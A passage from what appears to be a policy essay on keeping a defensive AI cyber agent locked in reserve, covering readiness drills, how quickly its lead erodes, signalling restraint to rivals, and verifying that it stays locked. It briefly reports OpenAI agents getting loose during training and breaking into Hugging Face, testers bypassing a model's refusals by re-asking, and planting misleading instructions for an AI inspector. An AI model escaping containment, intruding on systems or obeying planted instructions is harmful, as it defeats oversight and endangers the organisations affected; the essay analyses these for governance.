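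A government that copied the munitions model closely would therefore probably spend too much on chips and too little on testing, integration and practice with the people it plans to defend. In the shared reserve above, the replica network, the access arrangements and the outside tests together cost $7 million of the $16.5 million. If money became tight, giving up the recall fee for some of the chips would be safer than cutting any of these three.

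### How much use is too much

A vaccine plant can stay ready for a pandemic by making other vaccines, without alarming anyone. Keeping an AI reserve ready in the same way would mean running the agent on real systems, which its owner claims not to do. The owner can reduce this conflict by having ordinary agents work every day with the same chips, staff and access procedures, while the most capable agent stays locked except during drills.

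A few drills a year may not keep the reserve ready enough. The Javelin line was barely active before the war, and its output rose by 14 per cent although the manufacturer wanted to double it. Drills might likewise preserve the procedures without giving operators much confidence in the agent. Four three-day drills take up 12 days, about 3 per cent of the year, and an owner who ran them on a replica or a few minor systems could still fairly say that the agent was in reserve. If poor results then persuaded the owner to run it on live networks every Monday, rivals could reasonably call it deployed. Each increase in live running time would have a good practical justification, so the owner should set a limit before the first drill.

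## How quickly a held-back advantage is lost

A reserve can pass every drill and still lose value, because the attackers it may one day face keep improving. Its owner can lose the lead in three ways. The stored agent becomes outdated because it stays the same while leading systems improve. Rivals reach its level through better training methods, by copying it, or by stealing its weights. Developers also publish open-weight models of similar ability, which anyone with the necessary chips can run. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, tight security makes an agent harder to steal but doesn't keep it from becoming outdated.

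### An agent frozen for a year

METR's 50 per cent time horizon gives a rough measure of ageing. If the horizon of leading systems doubles every $d$ months, an agent that has spent $m$ months in storage faces systems with horizons longer than its own by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}.$$

The table shows how many times longer the leading agents' horizons would be than the held-back agent's, assuming it matched them when its owner held it back. Recent estimates put the doubling time for horizons near four months. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave roughly eight months for cyber tasks, but AISI has since shortened that figure.

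| Time in storage | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 8.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 64 | 10.8 | 8.0 |

Suppose the agent had a ten-hour horizon when it went into storage. A year later, leading systems would have horizons of 80 hours if the doubling time was four months, or about 33 hours if it was seven. On the simple reliability curve used earlier for breakout, the frozen agent would finish a 40-hour task about 6 per cent of the time. The newer systems would finish it 71 per cent of the time at the faster pace and 43 per cent at the slower one.

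An agent with eight times the horizon is not eight times as strong. A horizon is expressed in the hours a skilled person would need for a task, so it doesn't measure how fast an AI system works. The tasks are also a narrow sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, charts horizons for software engineering, at an 80 per cent success rate. And a horizon measures one agent working on a fixed task, whereas a defending agent has an opponent. An old agent may be well able to search a familiar network for an intruder, but it may not be able to fix flaws that only a newer model can find.

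Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much a newer model's advantage matters. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed it, so a newer model can succeed at an attack that an older one could not manage at all. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was then months behind the leading models. This is only one case, and the agents had already got in, but it suggests that a defender doesn't always need a model as capable as the attacker's.

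### Why a nuclear hedge ages more slowly

A country that worked out how to build a nuclear bomb decades ago could still build the same bomb today. The uranium or plutonium decays too slowly to matter to a planner. A nuclear hedge needs upkeep because engineers retire and missiles become obsolete, but a rival's better bomb doesn't make an old one less destructive. A defensive AI agent works by blocking attacks rather than threatening retaliation, so its value falls as attackers improve.

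The ingredients for nuclear weapons also stay scarce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines new methods that keep reducing the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

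That hasn't happened with bombs, but Toner thinks something like it happens with AI. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a government can restrict access to chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

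### How fast the required computing power falls

Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, and usually measure it as the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computing power needed in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 across the interval. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate by Ho and colleagues that puts the factor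 at about six a year.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it picks out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required training fell. The weighted average of these rates is about 60 times a year, and the median is 16. The paper's forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

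Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things:

- Ho and colleagues counted pretraining only. MIRI also included reinforcement learning and other later training.
- MIRI measured how quickly followers catch up with a level somebody has already reached. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs, and knows that the goal is possible. The rate at which better algorithms push the leaders themselves forward may be quite different.
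- Benchmarks exaggerate progress if their questions leak into the training data, or if developers train models to do well on them.
- Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that a rate of ten times a year would imply a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are not that different.

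Small samples make the problem worse. The slopes behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result, but withdrew the claim when the author removed them and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, but forecast a fall of about 13 times in a year for one score, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar direct check and found a median of about 10 times, within a range of 2 to 400, but calls the estimate quite unreliable. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though this is its author's own estimate and not Epoch AI's.

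To see what these rates mean for a reserve, suppose a rival can afford only a fraction $1/r$ of the computing power that went into the owner's agent. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the rival can train an equal agent after

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years.

| Yearly fall in requirement | Rival with a tenth of the computing power | Rival with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
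| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

These delays apply to a rival that learns of each new method as soon as it appears but buys no more chips. Buying more would shorten them. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A rival with few chips may also gain less from new methods than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest improvements help more as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper's experiments, switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and 26 in one 30 times larger. The experiments were tiny, though, so applying their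 results to real training runs means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) makes the same distinction between large and small budgets. Over the period it studied, the computing power used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms that developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the computing power needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The advantage of a held-back system may therefore last longer if it depends on being ahead of every rival than if it depends on a fixed skill staying rare. The paper also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computing power they needed for a given ability, so some of the lead may come from private methods, which the owner can try to keep secret.

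### Copying a model nobody can query

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower skip much of the leader's work. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of a larger language model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

A locked agent is harder to copy than a product that customers use every day, because rivals can't train on its answers. This protection is weaker if the owner also sells models from the same family, since a rival can distil those and add its own training. News that the agent exists also helps rivals, by showing that building one is worthwhile.

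It's also unclear how well distillation transfers the skills a defender would most want to keep rare. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat other open models at offensive cyber work but failed at the hardest levels of exploit development, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. If that is right, a follower can quickly learn a leader's ordinary abilities through distillation but still needs its own expensive training for the hardest ones. The evidence is weak, though, because it is a headline's suggestion about one model.

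### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the owner of a reserve has to consider every criminal group as well as rival governments. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index combining many benchmarks. It had estimated the lag at around three months the previous October. The gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

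AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February on short tasks testing particular skills, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer of these simulations. An October update listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

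Other estimates of the general lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten when they are private. It attributes the difference to developers of open models training, deliberately or not, on public test questions. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Part of the gap on private benchmarks may arise because testers often use outside companies to run open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

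AISI's finding that the cyber gap narrowed doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the general gap grew, since they cover different tasks and periods. A planner could reasonably assume a gap of anywhere from four to ten months. But all of these figures measure past leads. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, for example, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of its scores 4.3 months later. The owner of a reserve needs to know when open models will match a system that exists today, and nobody can measure that until it happens. AISI cautions that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

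The lag also starts when the leading companies release their models publicly. If a locked agent already matches the models they will release in three months, a four-month lag gives its owner about seven months before an open equivalent appears. If they stopped releasing their best models, as some of their employees want, open developers would have less to distil and the lag might lengthen.

Open release is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched leading systems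 within a year.

### The price of staying current

An owner could limit the loss by regularly retraining the reserve. If horizons double every four months, replacing the agent every four months keeps the owner within a factor of two of the leaders, provided each new agent starts level with theirs. The middle breakout estimate allows 39 days for reinforcement learning, testing and repair, so three cycles a year would take 117 days, about a third of the year. The owner would be repeatedly doing the kind of training and testing in which OpenAI's agents got loose, and would be building more capable agents as fast as anyone, even without deploying them.

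Judging by Xiaomi's spending, the reinforcement learning would cost a government only about $8 million a year. But each new agent also needs an up-to-date model to start from. Countries without a leading AI company would have to build such a model or depend on a foreign supplier to sell them one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that a coalition of middle powers would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build a competitive model, and about $100 billion more for every six months it delayed. He doubts that any treasury would pay that much.

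A cheaper option is to start each time from the best open-weight model, as Ward-Jackson and McBride propose for Europe. The reserve would then stay a few months behind instead of falling further behind. It would probably defend better against criminals, who use the same open models, than against a state with the newest systems. Whichever model the owner starts from, the practice range, the task library and the agreements with the organisations it defends can outlast several agents, so money spent on them loses value more slowly than money spent on weights.

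### What export controls and security can delay

The owner of a reserve can try to slow everyone else down instead of keeping up. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Export controls can limit how many countries assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, but they cannot stop somebody from running a dangerous model on eight chips in a basement. Controls might therefore delay a rival state that wants to overtake the reserve's owner, but they would do much less about criminals with an open-weight model.

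Even controls on training weaken with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the number of chips needed to train a model falls to a third each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, the requirement would reach 16 chips, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored facilities, a little under six years after 2022. If it fell to a tenth each year, this would take less than three years, and if it fell to a sixtieth, about 19 months. To keep the original level of ability out of reach, inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

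Barnett therefore thinks that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. They might have to interview researchers regularly about their work and give foreign inspectors access to classified AI research programmes. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a better method. He also warns against training a dangerous model at all. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and a government that deleted its copies could find it impossible to prove this to a rival. The owner of a finished agent held in reserve would thus have trouble convincing others that it had given the agent up.

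Good security, meanwhile, protects the owner's weights and private methods from thieves. It can't prevent a rival from discovering the same methods independently.

### Spending the lead on standing defences

Toner proposes using the delay to prepare. She calls the period between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help infrastructure companies rework their security, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. For biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

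Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear, and also blocks useful applications. They recommend adaptation alongside such limits, meaning steps that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

A buffer is long enough only if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Suppose a country's hospitals need nine months to replace their most vulnerable systems, starting on the day a closed model is shown to be capable of breaking into them. If open models catch up in four months, some hospitals remain exposed for up to five months. With a seven-month lag, the exposure lasts up to two months, and with a ten-month lag, the hospitals finish a month early. Toner suggests gaining time by delaying the release of dangerous models and forecasting their abilities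 sooner.

A reserve could help with the forecasting. A locked agent in a sealed range could reveal the hospitals' weaknesses three months before any public model could. If the work started then, a four-month lag would leave the hospitals exposed for two months instead of five. The agent could also look for flaws in copies of widely used software and report any it found to programmers. It would never touch a live network, and the fixes would still protect people after the agent was obsolete.

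Those fixes have to reach users quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. An owner who found hundreds of flaws and published the fixes slowly could leave the public less safe for a while, so the software's suppliers need to be ready before the agent starts looking.

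Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive at once. Researchers might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. She limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that are trying to escape control.

### A clock of a few months

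Together, these findings support an argument against holding anything back. After one company demonstrates a dangerous ability, its followers reproduce it within four to ten months, and some publish the weights. No one can recall published weights, so every defender has only those months to prepare, including those who had no part in creating the ability. AISI draws a milder conclusion, describing the lag as a short window in which defenders can act. The Next Web quotes a critic of open release, Papadatos, who says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

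The argument is persuasive for standing defences. Even the longest estimate of the lag is short compared with a hospital's budget cycle, and the uncertainty is a reason to start early. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to deploy the reserve. An agent that has lost its lead can still defend a network it knows well, and that may be enough against criminals using older or equal models. The agent may never have had a lead over a state that already has the newest systems.

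Leicht's view of what a lead is worth is another reason not to act in haste. He thinks a few months' lead in discovering a new material matters little if factories take two years to make anything from it. A lead matters more where each improvement speeds up the next, because the leader then starts each round of improvement ahead. He thinks an advantage in cyber abilities alone has had a somewhat limited effect so far, but that Europeans are right to worry about it.

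An owner who expects the agent's lead to vanish within months may be tempted to use it while the lead lasts. Setting an expiry date when the agent goes into storage would reduce that pressure, since everyone would know in advance when its replacement was due. The owner could also test the agent in the sealed range against each new leading open-weight model, since the weights are free. These tests would show whether the reserve could still stop an attack that anyone with enough chips could now launch.

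## Showing rivals a capability that has not been fielded

An owner who wants a reserve to deter attacks has to convince rivals both that it could field the agent quickly and that it won't do so as long as they hold back.

Showing rivals that a reserve agent can be activated quickly tends to make a promise of restraint less convincing. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example invites foreign observers to a drill in which its locked agent goes from storage to working on the network in two and a quarter hours. A government planning to attack the ministry learns that it would probably meet a working defence. But a government that fears the ministry might use the agent against foreign networks learns that it would get only about two hours' warning. The ministry could ease that fear by putting the agent behind seals that take days to remove, but then it couldn't activate the agent in time to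 stop a fast attack. Volpe argued that nuclear latency involves the same tension, and the attacks on Iran suggest the same.

The problem arises mainly between states. There is no need to promise restraint to a criminal gang, and a public demonstration would mostly help it adapt. But a company with a reserve may face the same problem as a state, because foreign governments may not distinguish between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. The study found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

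### Making a promise costly to break

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider the hard case, in which AI has given the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could prevail in every kind of contest indefinitely. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but adversaries who believed it was might go to war to prevent it.

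The owner of a reserve has much less power than that and promises more, since it says it will not field the system at all unless somebody attacks. But it has the same difficulty making others believe a promise about the future. Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal that might help. The table simplifies the games in their appendix. $V$ is what an aggressive owner would gain by breaking its promise, $m$ is the cost of the signal, and $r$ is the part of that cost the owner can recover by keeping its word.

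| Signal | AI example | Payoff from keeping the promise | Payoff from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty when using AI | $0$ | $V - m$ |
| Sunk cost | Money already spent on making models follow written rules | $-m$ | $V - m$ |
| Instalment cost | Future salaries for researchers who continue that work | $-m$ | $V - m$ |
| Reducible cost | Chips placed abroad, which the owner loses if it breaks its promise | $r - m$ | $V - m$ |

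Sunk and instalment costs fail because the owner pays $m$ whether or not it keeps its promise, so the cost doesn't affect its choice. An aggressive owner would pay, wait until it was strong enough, and then break the promise. Tying hands works if $m$ is at least as large as $V$, and a reducible cost works if $r$ is at least as large as $V$. In both cases even an aggressive owner would do better to keep its promise, so rivals can relax without knowing whether the owner is aggressive.

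Sunk costs are more useful for showing that a reserve is real, as Fuhrmann argued about enrichment plants. But a rival who sees a government pay for a practice range, reserved chips and trained staff learns nothing about whether the government will hold back from deploying the capability.

Patell and Guest also propose foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking the promise impossible or very difficult. A government might, for example, build only AI systems that refuse to help attack another country even when their operators order it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Since a little retraining can remove refusals, a rival would also need proof that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. A model that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a successor that would agree to.

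### When the owner or its power changes

All these signals have two problems. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem, in which a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. The other is the type shift problem. A signal may accurately reflect the present government's intentions, but new leaders can take over, or the current ones can change their minds once they have more power.

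The power shift problem should be milder for a defensive reserve. An agent that protects 20 public bodies would not make its owner dominant, so $V$ is fairly small, and ordinary penalties such as lost trade or damaged alliances might exceed it. This argument is weaker if the agent can also break into networks, because a rival will estimate $V$ from what thousands of copies of the agent could do under different orders.

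Type shift, the possibility that an owner's intentions change over time, is just as much a problem for AI held in reserve. A reserve may outlast several governments, and if the owner replaces the agent every few months to keep it current, rivals have to ask each time whether the new one is under the same restrictions. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy as a partial remedy, since fresh assurances are some evidence that intentions haven't changed.

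Public pledges are also weak because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country gains from it. They may not even find out. American law lets the president, in extraordinary circumstances, report a covert action to only eight members of Congress, and an agent quietly entering a foreign network could qualify as one. Patell and Guest propose tighter reporting rules, partly so that breaking a pledge would have political consequences.

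The owner of a reserve cannot adopt the strongest guarantee, because an agent that nobody could ever field would not deter anyone. The owner needs to promise not to field the agent unless attacked. The closest idea Patell and Guest discuss is Eric Drexler's active shield, a weapon that physically cannot act unless an adversary attacks first. Such a shield would have to recognise an attack correctly even though its owner would have reason to trick it into unlocking and an attacker would have reason to trick it into staying locked.

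Simpler limits are harder to fool. Patell and Guest point out that a geofence, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, only has to determine the weapon's location. For a network agent, the equivalent might be a data centre whose only outside connections are fixed lines to the 20 bodies the agent defends. Inspectors can trace a cable more easily than they can predict what a model will do. This is one of the few restraints that wouldn't slow activation, because the agent could still do its whole job. It would reassure rivals only if they also believed that the owner had no unrestricted agents elsewhere.

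Placing chips abroad needs more care. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. Americans could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. With a reserve, an attacker could pressure the host to cut the connection just when the owner needed it. The owner could avoid this by sending abroad only the chips it uses to train new agents and keeping at home the chips that would run the present agent.

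Attempts to reassure rivals can also alarm them. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for weapons developed with AI, or changes to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, could suggest that such weapons were close. Likewise, a government that announced safeguards for a reserve nobody had heard of would frighten some of its neighbours.

They conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to believe if rivals are sure that a state will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it, but rivals are seldom that sure. Several imperfect measures together may reduce rivals' fear enough to keep them from attacking, and these measures may need to work only until the balance of power changes.

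### What a demonstration gives away

Showing that a reserve works also helps rivals prepare for it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an essay on secret weapons, Green and Long (2017) observe that a new tank still works after an enemy learns about it, but some capabilities work only if they stay secret. Their example is alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea knew which flaws these methods exploited, it could fix them.

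Their best example is from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the capability, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. While the capability was secret, it couldn't deter anyone. Just telling an adversary about such a capability doesn't solve this, because the adversary may not believe the claim.

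*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may struggle to counter it. The earlier essay illustrates both considerations. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio. The listening method was not unique, and changing Soviet procedures would have been expensive. At about the same time, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States concealed a programme for disrupting Soviet military command, because the Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily.

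The dilemma is sharper for cyber tools than for bombs. A country that knows how its rival's bomb works still can't stop the explosion, but if it knows how a cyberattack works, it can make the attack useless overnight with a software update. Revealing a defensive agent is less risky, because an intruder gains little from knowing only that it exists, though knowing which signs it looks for or what instructions might mislead it would help a great deal.

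Under Green and Long's two tests, the owner can therefore reveal the agent's general ability without losing much, because competitors will probably match it within months anyway and no single fix would let them defeat a generally skilled defender. The owner should keep secret its detection methods, the unpublished software flaws it knows of and the details of the networks it protects.

A government may be able to show an agent's results without showing how the agent achieves them. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among its examples of governments choosing what to reveal. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review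 145* that a government can likewise prove that its missiles can hit a ship from a given distance and still conceal the technical data.

The owner of an AI agent could ask an outside body to test it on a range the owner has never seen and publish only the score. The owner could also let the agent look for flaws in widely used software, and publish the fixes once suppliers were ready. Each fix would show skill without revealing the weights. But a single success proves little about how fast the agent would be in an emergency, so the owner would also need to publish the results of timed drills.

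Observers can overestimate visible capabilities or underestimate hidden ones. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable with missiles and antennae on deck, while superior American systems were hidden inside the hull. Similarly, a hall full of chips may impress foreign observers more than a well-tested agent stored on a few drives.

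Secrecy also causes problems within the owner's government. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to take their effects, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", on trust. Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with is likely to disappoint. An owner that hides its reserve from rivals should still ensure that its intended users can train with it.

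### What outsiders can check

Some of what a reserve requires is visible. Few companies make AI chips, so governments can track sales, and large data centres appear in satellite images. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes undeclared data centres as easy to find. Scher and colleagues, however, think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but that this could change as governments see what AI is worth to them.

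The 3,000 chips in the reserve described earlier would be harder to find than the largest centres because they would draw only about 4 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. In a shared reserve they would also spend most of the year on commercial work, so finding them would show only that the owner had computing power.

Turning a tool model into an agent leaves much less for outsiders to see. Adding scaffolding is ordinary programming. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of power, but satellite images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a model to act or to answer mathematics questions. Even a precise record of a running model wouldn't show whether its outputs went to a person or to software that executed them.

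Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. They focus on training partly because controls on running models would have to be more invasive. For the owner of a tool model, checks on training would catch most serious attempts to build a good agent. A locked agent is already trained and only has to be run to be fielded, so its owner would have to accept the more invasive checks.

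A rival also has to be sure that the owner isn't using its declared agent and doesn't have an undeclared one somewhere else. Patell and Guest consider both hard to verify, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. The possibility of hidden copies makes it harder still.

Four kinds of check could each supply part of the evidence.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | State in late 2026 |
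|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | How well the agent performs in a test | What the owner does with it afterwards | Established for models that developers submit |
| Embedded evaluators | How staff use the agent from day to day | Work at other sites | Short visits to companies show the benefits and limits |
| Records of computing use | When chips run, and perhaps what kind of work they do | Undeclared chips, and what the work is for | Mostly research, with few working prototypes |
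| Inspections | Seals, chips and cables at a declared site | Hidden sites and extra copies | Proposals |

Outside evaluation is a good way to show rivals what a model can do. AISI's tests on simulated networks have already made public roughly what some models are capable of. These tests can't show that a model remains locked afterward.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a long time, could notice a new connection to a live network or a change in how staff use an agent. Even the brief METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI produced information that no outside test would have. But a rival government would want to know who chose the evaluators and whether the owner could censor them, and would probably not trust a group from the owner's country.

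Records of computing use have attracted the most technical work. IFP, an American think tank, described the main approaches in a 2026 report. Meters in a data centre could infer from power draw what kind of work the chips are doing, without sensitive information leaving the building. Secure mechanisms on the chips could confirm specific claims about their use. An inspector could also re-run a small sample of jobs and compare the results with the owner's records.

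A simple calculation shows what such spot checks can achieve. If the inspector re-runs a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the recorded jobs, and the owner has falsified $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

An inspector who re-runs 1 per cent of jobs has a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who has falsified 300 jobs, but less than a 10 per cent chance of catching one who has falsified ten. The method would therefore catch steady use of an agent much more reliably than a single short operation. The calculation assumes that re-running a false job always exposes it and that every job is in the records. It also leaves out jobs that the owner recorded truthfully but used for a forbidden purpose.

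IFP considers none of these technologies mature. It counts barely 50 people in the world working on them, and calls that count optimistic. It recommends a consortium of government and industry, prizes for teams that manage to cheat in mock agreements, and a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. If governments want an agreement before the technology is ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one flexible kind of on-chip control could take several years to develop.

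Inspectors could see more if the owner let them in. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips at first, because remote checks are at an early stage and an owner could evade them. But an inspector who can confirm that an agent is locked may also learn how it works. Hendrycks and colleagues and IFP both suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would examine secret files on site and report only whether the owner had kept the agreement. In IFP's version, inspectors would then wipe its memory. Both governments would have to trust the same system, and the owner could try to plant misleading instructions in the files it reads.

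Physical checks therefore seem the most practical first step for a reserve. An inspector could seal the drives, count the chips and confirm that the only lines out of the building go to the networks the owner has listed. The owner would have to go through this again whenever it replaced the agent. These checks would make it harder to field the agent secretly at the declared site, but they couldn't rule out secret fielding elsewhere.

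### The case for sabotaging a rival's project

A rival that can't verify that a state is holding its AI system in reserve may prefer to sabotage the system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leading states can already sabotage one another's AI systems. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds.

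Rivals could choose among increasingly drastic measures:

1. They spy on the project to learn what it is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. They sabotage it secretly, for example by bribing insiders to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack its computers, cooling or power supply through cyberspace.
4. They bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them.
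5. They threaten other things the state values, or widen the conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can't easily protect a large AI project from sabotage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They therefore expect MAIM to arise without a treaty, as long as governments understand their own vulnerability.

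To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments make clear which actions would lead to which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also intend the standoff to be temporary. They have little faith in voluntary restraint, because armed forces want the abilities that a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Someone who accepted this argument would also be sceptical of an unverified reserve.

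Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that it works only if states can see one another's projects clearly and can sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the AI but weak enough to let rival governments in, which is a difficult balance. The paper rates the risk of war under MAIM as high, though it acknowledges that sabotage could slow dangerous development without much cooperation.

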